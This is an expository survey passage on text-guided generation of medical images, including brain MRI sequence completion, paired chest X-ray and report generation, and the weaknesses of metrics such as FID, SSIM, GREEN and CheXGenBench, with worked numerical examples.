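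Kim and colleagues scored the similarity of the four sequences in each set, with 1 meaning identical. Generated sets averaged 0.743, real sets 0.757 and randomly mixed real images 0.659. The shared outlines guarantee part of this agreement, and the score is an average over the slice, so a small lesion could be missing from one sequence without lowering it much. The mutation was harder to control, as two clinicians named the intended type 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The team kept only slices with a visible tumour, so the model did not learn to generate healthy ones.

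Mohamed and colleagues generated whole MRI volumes from prompts about disease. One dataset held 7,107 FLAIR scans from ten trials in multiple sclerosis, which leaves bright lesions in the brain's white matter. The other held 1,874 T1 scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. A typical prompt was "Subject has high lesion load", where high meant more than 25 ml of lesions, moderate 10 to 25 ml and minimal less than 10 ml. The Alzheimer's prompts gave the diagnosis as normal, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's. The model takes sentences as input, but the prompts in each dataset covered only three conditions, so it was not trained on requests such as a single lesion in the left frontal lobe.

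The team generated versions of the same synthetic brain with more or less disease by keeping the starting noise fixed and changing the text prompt. A classifier then judged whether each volume showed the requested disease state. For multiple sclerosis, 94.6% of the best model's volumes matched the request, close to the classifier's 96.5% accuracy on real scans. For Alzheimer's disease, the best model reached 72%, compared with 83.3% on real scans. Multiple sclerosis lesions appear as bright spots, while Alzheimer's appears as gradual shrinkage, which is presumably harder to generate and to recognise.

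Stronger guidance made the images follow the prompt more closely, but it also changed more than the lesions. In one of the latent diffusion models, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 3 increased the classifier's agreement from 86% to 100% for multiple sclerosis, but reduced the similarity between versions of the same brain from 0.964 to 0.898. The 100% is also higher than the classifier's score on real patients, probably because strong guidance produces unusually clear-cut cases.

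Full radiology reports are harder to use as prompts. In *Prompt-Guided Latent Diffusion with Predictive Class Conditioning for 3D Prostate MRI Generation*, Grabke, Haider and Taati (2025) trained a model called CCELLA on 3D prostate scans, most of them paired with the original report. CLIP's text encoder cuts off long reports, so they used FLAN-T5, a general-purpose language model, and trained an adapter between it and the denoising network.

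The report text alone did not help. Grabke and colleagues measured FID with a network made for 3D medical scans, which gives much smaller values than the usual network.

| What the model received in training | 3D FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|
| No report and no label | 0.071 |
| A label only: suspicious for cancer or not | 0.077 |
| Report text only | 0.080 |
| Report text and label, supplied separately | 0.048 |
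| Report text, with the adapter also learning to predict the label | 0.025 |

The adapter apparently needs the label to learn which parts of a report matter for the image. CCELLA generates only T2 images, but radiologists read at least three sequences to write a prostate report, so much of the report describes findings on scans the model was not trained on.

MR-SYNTH, by Avci and colleagues, generates a 3D brain MRI from a sentence that lists the scanner's maker, model and field strength, the type of sequence and the exact timings. It does not mention disease. Software can write the sentence because scanners store these settings in the header of every image file. When the team varied the timings, the appearance of the generated brains changed as physics predicts.

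Avci and colleagues used their own encoder, MR-CLIP, to check how well each image matched its settings. When the guidance scale was between 4 and 6, the generated brain images scored around 0.37, about as well as real ones. But MR-CLIP also supplies the signal that steers the generator, so the test is partly circular. Avci and colleagues list checks by expert readers as future work.

CCELLA and MR-SYNTH both use a ready-made autoencoder and keep it fixed, so neither can generate a lesion that the autoencoder cannot represent. *BrainG3N* (2026) argues that training an autoencoder only to restore voxels favours voxel accuracy over clinical content. It instead generates scans in the space of an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of scans. None of these models can generate a complete MRI study from text, which would require turning a full report into a matched set of 3D sequences.

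### Starting from a patient's scan

TUMSyn takes a patient's existing brain scan and predicts how another sequence would look. In *Towards General Text-guided Image Synthesis for Customized Multimodal Brain MRI Generation*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained and tested it on 31,407 scans of seven types from 13 datasets, with patients aged from 2 to over 100. The prompt includes the patient's age and sex and the desired scan's field strength, scanner, voxel size and timings such as $TE$, but no information about disease.

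Training has two stages. In the first, a text encoder and an image encoder learn to match scans with their descriptions, in the manner of CLIP. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, $v_i$ for scan $i$ and $t_j$ for description $j$, and training minimises

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_i,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $\cos$ measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a batch has two scans and $\tau$ is 0.1. If the first scan has a similarity of 0.8 with its own description and 0.3 with the other, its loss is 0.007. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.31, so training widens the gap between them. A second term compares each description with all the scans in the same way. Each batch had 27 scans, one for each class of scanner settings in the data, which forces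 the text encoder to use the settings.

In the second stage, the text encoder stays fixed while a synthesis network learns to use it. The network encodes the patient's scan in blocks of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels and combines it with the text through cross-attention. A decoder then predicts the brightness at any coordinate, so a user can request smaller voxels than the original scan had. The network isn't a diffusion model and uses no random noise. Training minimises the average absolute difference between its output and the patient's real scan in the requested sequence.

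Accuracy fell by up to 1.12 decibels when the team replaced TUMSyn's specialised text encoder with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on a much larger collection of biomedical images and text. On four outside datasets, TUMSyn performed almost as well as models trained specifically on each one.

Avci and colleagues, who have a competing system, got a much worse result for TUMSyn on ordinary hospital scans. They used each system to convert T1 scans to T2, then had software outline brain structures in both the generated and the real T2 scans. They measured how well the outlines matched with the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap). On 20 patients from the London hospitals, TUMSyn scored 0.38 and their own system 0.78. On a research dataset that TUMSyn had trained on, both scored about 0.9. The London test favours Avci and colleagues' system, which learned from other patients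 at the same hospitals, but that doesn't explain why TUMSyn scored so much lower there than on the research dataset. TUMSyn's developers acknowledge that it can produce over-smoothed images when the input differs from its training data.

UniSyn, from largely the same group as TUMSyn, extends the method to CT and to PET, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer. It replaces cross-attention with simple arithmetic. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Unisyn*, give the system two prompts, one for the scan the patient has and one for the scan wanted. A text encoder called NeuroCLIP turns each prompt into a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$ for each of 768 image features. The system uses the first pair to strip the old contrast from the image features $f_s$ and the second pair to apply the new one:

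$$f_0=\frac{f_s-\beta_s}{\alpha_s},\qquad f_t=\alpha_t f_0+\beta_t$$

For instance, a feature might have the value 0.9 in a T1 scan. If the T1 prompt gives a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.4, then $f_0$ is 1.0, which is meant to represent the anatomy alone. If the FLAIR prompt gives a scale of 0.2 and a shift of 0.1, the new value is 0.3.

The arithmetic improved accuracy on T1-to-T2 conversion to 30.4 decibels, from 29.4 with cross-attention. UniSyn also beat TUMSyn on all six conversions tested, by 0.45 to 0.91 decibels, but five of the six produced CT or PET images, which TUMSyn was not built to make.

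In this formula, the scale and shift depend only on the prompts, so they are the same at every point in the brain. A lesion can therefore appear in the FLAIR output only if its features in the T1 scan already differ from those of healthy tissue. If both have a T1 feature value of 0.9, for example, UniSyn will give both 0.3 in the FLAIR.

### Prompting for a disease and prompting for a contrast

Changing the disease in a prompt changes what is in the body, while changing the contrast only alters how the same body looks. Kim and colleagues mapped which parts of the image each word affected in their generator and found signs of this difference. "FLAIR" and "MR" affected the whole image, while "glioma" affected small areas where a tumour was likely.

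Images from the two kinds of prompt support different claims. When Mohamed and colleagues prompt for a high lesion load, the generated scan shows lesions because they asked for them. The FLAIR image that TUMSyn generates from a woman's T1 scan is a prediction about her brain, and a real FLAIR scan could show it to be wrong.

That check is only possible if the real sequence was acquired. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also used TUMSyn to generate proton density images for 2,864 scans from a study of American children that had never collected such images. The team instead checked that brain regions had similar volumes in the generated images and the original T1 scans. This can confirm that the anatomy was preserved, but not that the proton density contrast is correct.

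A request to change only the contrast of an MRI can still affect how disease appears. Avci and colleagues write that their method only partially separates disease from contrast, so it may treat a sign of disease as part of a scanner's style. The sample prompts in *SynerMedGen* (2026) show another way this could happen. One tells a model to turn a T2 slice into T1 "by changing contrast only", but the prompt for the reverse conversion adds that many lesions "trend hyperintense", meaning bright. A model that applies this rule too readily could brighten a spot that should stay dark.

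In one test, TUMSyn's images tended to understate disease, especially when it was mild. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. On real T1 scans, it was on average 751 cubic millimetres smaller in patients with Alzheimer's than in healthy people. On T1 images that TUMSyn made from FLAIR, the difference was 648 cubic millimetres, or 86% of the real one. For people with mild impairment, the difference was 416 cubic millimetres on real scans and 270 on synthetic ones, or 65% of the real one.

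Some systems combine the two kinds of prompt. *Adaptive Clinical-Aware Latent Diffusion for Multimodal Brain Image Generation* (2026) presents ACADiff, which generates a missing brain scan from the available scans and a clinical text prompt, so that the result follows patterns typical of a disease. This may bring the image closer to the real one on average. But if the prompt includes a suspected diagnosis, the image may show signs of it because the prompt mentioned it. A doctor who took the image as support for the diagnosis would be counting the same suspicion twice.

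### One prompt, two models

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old woman's T1 scan shows a small dark spot beside the left ventricle, one of the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The spot could be a white-matter lesion, which would be bright on FLAIR, or a harmless pocket of fluid around a blood vessel, which would be dark. She could not lie still long enough for the FLAIR, so her doctor types "FLAIR brain MRI at 3T, woman aged 62, white-matter lesion beside the left ventricle" into two models.

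A text-only model that has learned about such lesions returns a FLAIR image with a bright spot beside the left ventricle. The model did not use her scan, and the spot is there because the doctor typed it. If the doctor removes the last phrase, the spot will probably disappear, which is equally uninformative about her brain. The image could show a student what such a lesion looks like, but it is not evidence about hers.

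A sequence-completion model such as TUMSyn also takes her T1 scan as input. The generated scan shows her own ventricles and folds, with the spot in the right place. The phrase about the lesion should have little effect, because the text encoder learned only from patient details and scanner settings. So the model has to infer the spot's brightness from the T1 scan, which is consistent with both explanations.

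How it resolves the doubt depends on how it was trained. Suppose that 60% of such spots in the training data were fluid, with a FLAIR brightness of 0.1, and 40% were lesions, with a brightness of 0.8. For a model that always predicts $x$, somewhere between the two, the average absolute error is

$$0.6\,(x-0.1)+0.4\,(0.8-x)=0.26+0.2x$$

This is smallest at $x=0.1$, so a model trained like TUMSyn would draw every such spot dark and miss all the lesions. Training on squared error would push the model towards the average, 0.38, which is a grey spot that matches neither possibility. A diffusion model would draw a bright spot in about 40% of runs and a dark one in the rest, so the same woman could appear to have a lesion in one run and not in the next.

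The T1 scan already showed the position and rough size of the spot, so the doctor can rely on the completed image for those, but not for what the spot is. A clean area on the completed image doesn't rule out a lesion there either, because some lesions that are bright on FLAIR are invisible on T1. A T2 scan of the same woman would help more than any change to the prompt. Fluid is usually darker on T1 and brighter on T2 than a lesion, so a model that received both scans would have evidence for telling them apart.

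## Generating an image and its report together

Software that writes radiology reports learns from X-rays paired with reports, so a synthetic X-ray is useful for training the software only if it comes with a matching report. If the report mentions a small right pleural effusion, for example, the image has to show one.

Developers make such pairs in three ways. They can start from the text, using a real report or one written by a language model, and generate an image to match. RoentGen-v2's developers did this with real impressions. They can generate the image first and have a second model write a report about it. Or they can train a single model on X-rays and reports together and let it generate both. All three aim at the same joint probability of an image $x$ and a report $r$, which splits in either order:

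$$p(x,r)=p(r)\,p(x\mid r)=p(x)\,p(r\mid x)$$

Whether a system generates the image or the report first matters only because models are imperfect. They make different errors when generating images than when generating text, so the order affects which errors end up in the pair.

### Image first: CXR-IRGen

Shentu and Al Moubayed's *CXR-IRGen* starts from the disease labels in MIMIC-CXR. Software turns the labels into a sentence listing the findings that are present, absent or uncertain, and picks a real training X-ray with the same labels. A retrained Stable Diffusion model then generates a new X-ray from the sentence and this reference image.

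The report comes from the compressed image, or latent, rather than the finished picture. A small network converts the latent into a list of numbers that represents a whole report, and the language model BART expands the list into text. BART learned this by rebuilding real reports from compressed versions of them.

To score the reports, Shentu and Al Moubayed used software that extracts the findings from a text, and compared the generated report with the original one. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of reported findings that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of true findings that the report includes:

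$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On real X-rays, the best version scored 0.293. With the same report writer, the score on generated X-rays rose from 0.254 after the image generator had trained for 5,000 steps to 0.372 after 10,000. A diagnostic classifier's average AUROC also rose, from 0.69 to 0.93, above its 0.80 on real X-rays. Shentu and Al Moubayed suspect overfitting, meaning that the generator had learned to exaggerate the features that classifiers use. Agreement between image and report can therefore improve because the images have become less like those of real patients.

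### One sequence of tokens: UniXGen and LLM-CXR

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Generative Model for View-Specific Chest X-ray Generation*, trained a single transformer called UniXGen, since renamed ViewXGen, on 204,102 MIMIC-CXR studies. Its image tokenizer, a VQGAN, describes each block of 16 × 16 pixels by a list of numbers $z$, and then replaces that list with the nearest entry $e_m$ in a fixed codebook:

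$$v=\arg\min_m\lVert z-e_m\rVert$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the codebook contained (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.0). A block described by (0.6, 0.1) would be replaced by the first entry, which is closer, and the small difference would be lost. UniXGen's codebook has 1,024 entries, so each token takes 10 bits to store. A 512 × 512 X-ray becomes 1,024 tokens, or 1,280 bytes, about as much as 200 words of plain text. If the image spans 40 cm, each token covers a square about 12 mm wide.

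During training, the team joined the report and up to three X-rays from the same study in random order, so the transformer learned to generate reports from images and images from reports. Learning both tasks seems to improve the reports, as UniXGen's had an F1 of 0.420, compared with 0.353 for the same design trained only to write reports.

The generated X-rays still didn't always match their reports. Three clinicians rated the match on a scale from 1 to 5. For frontal views, generated images scored 3.63 and real ones 4.18, so even a radiologist's report doesn't fully match its X-ray. In one case the report described a large right effusion and UniXGen drew a small one. It drew the right size when it was also given the patient's side view. A small effusion may occupy only a few of the 1,024 image tokens, so leaving it out adds little to the training loss.

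In *LLM-CXR*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from a language model with 3 billion parameters that already followed written instructions, and added the image codes to its vocabulary as if they were new words. The usual VQGAN training rewards reconstructions that look like the original images, which can erase small lesions, so they added a penalty for any difference that a network trained on X-rays would detect.

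Training then covered four tasks: following ordinary instructions, generating an X-ray from a report, writing a report from an X-ray, and answering questions about an X-ray. A final round of training used only each patient's first study, to avoid reports that refer to earlier scans.

LLM-CXR was much better at generating images of pneumothorax than at reporting it. When a classifier compared its generated images with the originals, the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.75. When its reports on real X-rays were compared with the radiologists' reports, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Its coarse image tokens, which each cover about 25 mm of the patient, may be part of the reason. But none of the other report-generating models in the comparison scored above 0.53, including UniXGen at twice the resolution. If a model like this generates an image of a pneumothorax and then writes a report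 from that image, the report will probably omit the pneumothorax.

### Unified models of 2025 and 2026

*Discrete Diffusion Models with MLLMs for Unified Medical Multimodal Generation* (2025) introduced MeDiM, a diffusion model that generates an image and its report at the same time. It represents both as tokens. Training replaces a growing share of the tokens with blanks, rather than adding noise, and the model learns to fill them in. To draw an X-ray from a report, MeDiM keeps the report and starts with a blank image. To write a report from an X-ray, it keeps the image and starts with a blank report. To generate a pair, it starts with both blank.

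MeDiM is built on a language model but uses later tokens as well as earlier ones, so a half-finished report and the image can influence each other. When it was restricted to earlier tokens, as language models usually are, its images had blurred edges and its reports were disorganised.

Human raters and an automatic judge rated the model's image-report pairs as more consistent than those of competing models. Training a report-writing model on the pairs also improved its word-overlap scores by 6% to 32%, but that test used pathology slides. Synthetic pairs have so far helped little in training models to write chest X-ray reports.

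*CheXmix* (2026) also treats an X-ray and its report as one sequence, without the separate step many models use to match images with text. Other recent systems, such as *UniMedVL* (2025), cover many kinds of scan. *UniMedVL* trained one model on 5.6 million examples to both interpret and generate medical images.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained MedUAG, the strongest model in a direct comparison, on more than 6 million examples from 14 types of imaging. It has separate branches for text and images, and the image branch uses a continuous latent instead of a codebook. On the team's own benchmark of 12 image tasks, MedUAG beat UniMedVL on most measures. It also answered 71.3% of questions about medical images correctly, compared with 69.2% for UniMedVL, but its generated images matched their text slightly less well (0.396 against 0.403).

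Combining many tasks in one model involves trade-offs. A version of MedUAG that skipped the first stage of medical training was worse at converting and restoring scans but better at generating new ones, with an FID of 128 instead of 168 (lower is better). Meng and colleagues tested images and answers separately, so their results don't show whether MedUAG's image and report for the same request would agree.

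### How accurate report writers are on real X-rays

A model is unlikely to write more reliable reports for synthetic X-rays than for real ones. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five report-writing models with radiologists on 478 patients who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or breathing problems. Each patient also had a CT scan on the same day. Three thoracic radiologists rated every report without being told who or what had written it.

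They used an American College of Radiology scale whose worst score means an unacceptable, clinically significant miss. They also marked as a hallucination anything that a single frontal X-ray could not show, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. The last two columns of the table use the CT scan as the reference.

| Report source | Serious misses | Acceptable with minor edits at most | Hallucinations | Effusions found | Correct when no effusion |
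|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 43.1% | 97.5% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 68.3% | 92.0% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 43.6% | 91.3% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 48.0% | 97.1% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 90.2% |

AIRead, a commercial product, did better than the radiologists, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. The radiologists' reports had a median of five words, and many were written by specialists whose workload had increased during a doctors' strike. Two senior members of the team are also the chief technical officer and medical director of AIRead's maker, although a colleague without ties to the company handled the data. The radiologists' hallucination rate was low partly because the team had excluded patients whose original reports mentioned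 an earlier scan.

Some of the hallucinations could mislead a doctor. Lingshu described a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman who had none. MAIRA-2 and Lingshu compared patients' X-rays with earlier ones that the models had never received. For a 26-year-old man with a large right pneumothorax, MedVersa added a statement about communication with a physician, while Lingshu missed the pneumothorax. Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces in the study, whereas AIRead and the radiologists each found seven.

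Invented comparisons probably come from the training reports, many of which refer to earlier scans. UniXGen made them too, calling an enlarged heart "stable from prior exam" in one sample report although its input contained no earlier examination. One remedy is to supply the earlier scan. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a model that writes reports and receives the patient's previous X-ray and report. A synthetic patient has no previous X-ray, so for synthetic pairs it is simpler to remove comparisons from the training reports.

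### How the errors add up

Suppose a team requests 100 X-rays with a small right effusion, and the generator draws the effusion in 80 of them. The 80% is an assumption, but the report writer's figures below are AIRead's from the Seoul study.

If the team uses the prompt as the report, 80 pairs are right. In the other 20, the report mentions an effusion that isn't in the image. A report-writing model trained on these pairs would learn to mention effusions in normal chests.

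If AIRead writes the reports from the images, it finds about 55 of the 80 effusions and correctly reports no effusion in 18 of the other 20 images. Image and report now agree in 73 pairs, fewer than before, but only 55 of those show the effusion the team asked for. A team that wanted 100 examples of a rare finding would therefore have far fewer than it thinks.

More generally, if the generator draws the finding in a share $g$ of images, and the report writer has sensitivity $s$ (the share of findings it detects) and specificity $c$ (the share of images without the finding that it gets right), writing the report from the image gives more consistent pairs only when

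$$g\,s+(1-g)\,c>g,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad g<\frac{c}{1-s+c}$$

With AIRead's figures, the threshold is 74%. Copying the prompt becomes safer as the generator improves, while writing the report from the image becomes safer as the report writer improves. The Seoul figures may be too low for this purpose, because CT shows effusions that no X-ray can show, or too high, because small effusions are harder to find than large ones.

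The team could also keep only the pairs in which AIRead's report agrees with the prompt. That would leave about 57 pairs, 55 of them correct, but it would also discard 25 correct pairs, probably those with the faintest effusions. The remaining dataset would be accurate but contain mostly obvious cases, which are the least useful to a report writer.

Training one model on both images and reports doesn't remove these errors. UniXGen can generate either one first, and whichever comes second can omit the effusion. MeDiM fills in both together, so each can influence the other, but they may still disagree.

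### Measuring whether a report is correct

Suppose the correct report is "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." One model generates "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." Another generates "Slight fluid at the right base. Both lungs fully expanded." The second model's report is essentially right, but the first model's could lead a doctor to drain the wrong side.

Measures of word overlap rank the wrong report higher. BLEU, the best known, counts how many words and short phrases in the generated text also occur in the reference. Five of the six words in the wrong report match, compared with one of the ten in the right one. ROUGE and METEOR also depend largely on shared wording. Most reports also repeat the same phrases about healthy lungs, so a model can score well by copying them.

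Other measures try to compare the medical content:

- **Label measures** such as CheXbert F1 use software to extract a fixed list of findings from each report. The labels don't record the side, so the wrong report gets a perfect score.
- **RadGraph F1** breaks each report into terms and the relations between them, such as "effusion" located at "pleural". In the wrong report, four of five terms match and two of three relations do, for an average of about 0.73.
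- **RaTEScore** also extracts medical terms, but compares them by meaning and gives some types more weight. It can therefore recognise that "fluid" and "effusion" are close.
- **GREEN** uses a language model to find errors and judge which ones matter clinically. The score is the number of matching findings divided by that number plus the number of significant errors. The wrong report has one matching finding and one significant error, so it scores 0.5.

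In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) tested these measures against radiologists' judgments. They had MedGemma write ten reports for each of 97 MIMIC-CXR studies. Two radiologists compared the reports with the images in 12 categories, such as pneumothorax and heart outline, and judged whether each category mattered for the patient. A report passed if it was correct in every category that mattered. The team then calculated how closely each measure's ranking of the studies matched the radiologists' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

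| Measure | Agreement with radiologists | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| RaTEScore | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.13 | −0.34 to 0.09 |

GREEN did best, presumably because it also separates serious errors from trivial ones. The next three metrics scored too closely to rank with 97 studies. CheXbert F1 showed no useful agreement. This casts doubt on the F1 scores for CXR-IRGen, UniXGen and LLM-CXR, which rely on the same kind of label.

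Much of the earlier literature used the weaker measures. Of the 13 well-known studies that Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) checked in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, four used BLEU or ROUGE, six used labels and none used RadGraph F1, though not all 13 were about writing reports. Hartsock and Rasool (2024), in *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, also list the lack of proper measures among the field's main problems.

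All of these measures compare one text with another. If a synthetic report repeats the prompt, it will get a perfect GREEN score against the prompt even when the image shows none of what the prompt describes. Only a check that uses the image can detect this. The reference text can also be wrong, and in Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, 30 of the 97 original reports failed the radiologists' test. Generators trained on MIMIC-CXR therefore learn partly from pairs that don't match.

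Only 39.4% of MedGemma's reports passed, compared with 69% of the originals. Kontogeorgis and colleagues also tested whether conformal prediction could limit the problem. This statistical method returns a set of candidate reports and is designed to include at least one good one with a chosen probability. It doesn't identify which report is good or flag individual statements.

The team wanted the returned set to include a good report 70% of the time, and first calibrated the method with CheXbert labels. One version returned about five of the ten candidate reports and included a good one 67% to 68% of the time. Another met the target but returned nearly all ten. When the team calibrated the first version on the radiologists' judgements instead, its best-performing setting reached 73% but returned 8.6 reports on average. A doctor would then have to compare almost every candidate with the X-ray,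 which takes longer than writing one report.

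## Evidence from automated image measurements

Published studies of synthetic scans use automated scores more often than human readers. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging*, Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies and found that 101 reported an automated quality score, while 50 used human readers. They rated only 60 studies as having a low overall risk of bias. Automated scores are inexpensive, easy to repeat and able to cover thousands of images. But each one measures something narrower than quality, and the best known, FID, does not use the prompt.

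### FID

To calculate an FID, software first passes every image through an encoder, a network that turns the image into a list of numbers called features. It does this for a set of real images and a set of generated ones. It then summarises each set by the mean of every feature ($\mu$) and by a covariance matrix ($\Sigma$), which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

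$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the encoder had only one feature, the formula would reduce to

$$\text{FID}=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real X-rays, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in generated ones. The FID is 1 + 1 = 2, and half of it arises because the generated images are too alike.

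The FID formula uses only means and spreads, so generated images can get a perfect score even when they are very different from the real ones. If half the generated images had the value 3 and the other half 7, their mean would be 5 and their standard deviation 2, the same as for the real images. The FID would be 0, even though most real images lie between 3 and 7.

The FID formula doesn't use the prompts either. A generator could draw every left pneumothorax on the right and every right one on the left. If the two sides were about equally common, its FID would hardly change, because the overall mix of images would be about the same.

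### Precision, recall and coverage

FID combines realism and variety in one number, so some researchers measure them separately, using the same features to find which images are close to each other. Around each real image, they draw a ball that reaches one of its nearest real neighbours. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

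For example, suppose four real images have feature values of 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the last shows a rare disease, and four generated images have values of 1.5, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. The ball around each image extends to its nearest neighbour in the same set. All four generated images fall inside a real image's ball, so precision is 100%. No generated image falls inside the ball around the real image at 10, so coverage is 75%. The generated images are so close together that their balls contain only the real images at 1 and 2, so recall is 50%. A generator that drew only healthy lungs could have excellent precision, and only coverage and recall would reveal the problem.

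These measures also don't take the prompt into account. They depend on the encoder, because two images count as neighbours only if the encoder gives them similar features. If it gives a small pneumothorax almost the same features as a healthy lung, a generator that leaves out the pneumothorax scores about as well as one that includes it.

### Comparing an image with a scan, a prompt or a label

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images directly. In each small window it compares their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ between them:

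$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the software averages the result over all windows. Identical images score 1. SSIM suits sequence completion, where the patient's real scan can serve as the reference, but errors in small areas barely change the average. If a completed scan scores 0.20 in the 1% of windows where a lesion is missing and 0.95 everywhere else, its average is still 0.943. A slight blur across the whole image could lower the average more.

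In text-only generation, researchers instead use SSIM to compare generated images with each other, usually at several scales (MS-SSIM), and treat a low score as a sign of variety.

Image-text alignment measures how well an image fits its prompt. An encoder trained on pairs of X-rays and reports scores the match by cosine similarity, as in TUMSyn's training. Because one score covers the whole image and the whole sentence, it can be high when the two share a general topic, even if a finding is on the wrong side or is the wrong size.

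Another check is to label the synthetic images with a classifier trained on real scans and compare the labels with the prompts, as RoentGen-v2's developers did. This at least tests for particular diseases, but most such classifiers have no label for side or size. A classifier that has learned to recognise pneumothorax by the chest tube would also find pneumothorax in an image that shows only the tube. A higher score than real scans get is also a warning, as with CXR-IRGen.

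### CheXGenBench

Results from different papers are hard to compare because teams use different encoders, test images and amounts of training. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) tested 11 generators under one protocol, which also covers privacy and how useful the images are for training other software. They trained nine, each for 20 passes over the same 237,388 MIMIC-CXR images, and used the other two, LLM-CXR and the X-ray model RadEdit, as released. All 11 then generated images for a test set of 5,034.

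To extract image features, the team used RadDino, an encoder trained on 838,000 X-rays, instead of the usual network trained on photographs. They argue that the usual network is a poor fit for medical images and that an older X-ray network is too weak. The older X-ray network gave five of the 11 models the same FID, 0.001, including one that scored 122.4 with RadDino. However, the network trained on photographs gave almost the same ranking as RadDino, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped, so using RadDino changed the scale of the scores but not the conclusions in this comparison.

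| Model | FID (lower is closer) | Alignment with prompt | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sana | 54.2 | 0.695 | 0.674 | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| Pixart Sigma | 60.2 | 0.697 | 0.666 | 0.522 | 0.506 |
| RadEdit | 69.7 | 0.677 | 0.397 | 0.544 | 0.285 |
| LLM-CXR | 71.2 | 0.319 | 0.782 | 0.041 | 0.459 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 91.3 | 0.044 | 0.632 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| Flux.1-Dev | 122.4 | 0.036 | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.326 |
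| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 125.2 | 0.357 | 0.488 | 0.301 | 0.217 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 186.5 | 0.197 | 0.530 | 0.049 | 0.038 |

Sana had the best FID, recall and coverage. LLM-CXR had the best precision, but its recall was only 4%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had a better FID than version 1.4, but its alignment score was near zero. Its images looked more like chest X-rays but had almost no relation to the prompts, so reporting only the FID would have made it seem the better model.

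The ranking partly reflects how the team trained each model. They retrained all 0.6 billion of Sana's parameters, but left Flux's 12 billion fixed and trained only a small add-on, a method called LoRA that takes less computation. When they made the add-on four times larger, Flux's FID fell from 122.4 to 95.2. The prompts matter too, as Cai and colleagues found when they rewrote Sana's. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 147.3 with the original report impressions and 125.2 with the more detailed descriptions that the benchmark uses.

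### Rare diseases and small test groups

Dutt and colleagues also calculated FID separately for 14 labels. Sana's scores ranged from 44.6 for healthy chests to 199.5 for "pleural other", which covers abnormalities of the lining around the lungs that have no label of their own. The training set has 78,939 healthy images and 2,024 with "pleural other". Across the labels, the team reports a correlation of 0.947 between how common a condition is and how well the models generate it. They conclude that the models mainly reproduce common cases and fail on rare ones.

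According to the appendix, the team averaged each label's FID over ten models (all except LLM-CXR), ranked the 14 labels by this average and by their frequency in the training set, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation is therefore based on 14 pairs of ranks. The calculation also seems to include some FID values entered in the wrong columns. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an FID of 101 for pneumonia and 168 for healthy chests, while the closely related version 1.4 has 164 and 106. Some values for version 2 also look misplaced. Without versions 1.5 and 2, the correlation rises to 0.996, and the two rankings differ only in the order of lung opacity and pleural effusion.

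The match between how common a disease is and how well its generated images score is suspiciously good. Some diseases are much easier to generate than others, so a few common but subtle findings should score badly and a few rare but obvious ones should score well. Another explanation is that rare diseases have fewer test images, and small samples raise FID even if the generator is perfect.

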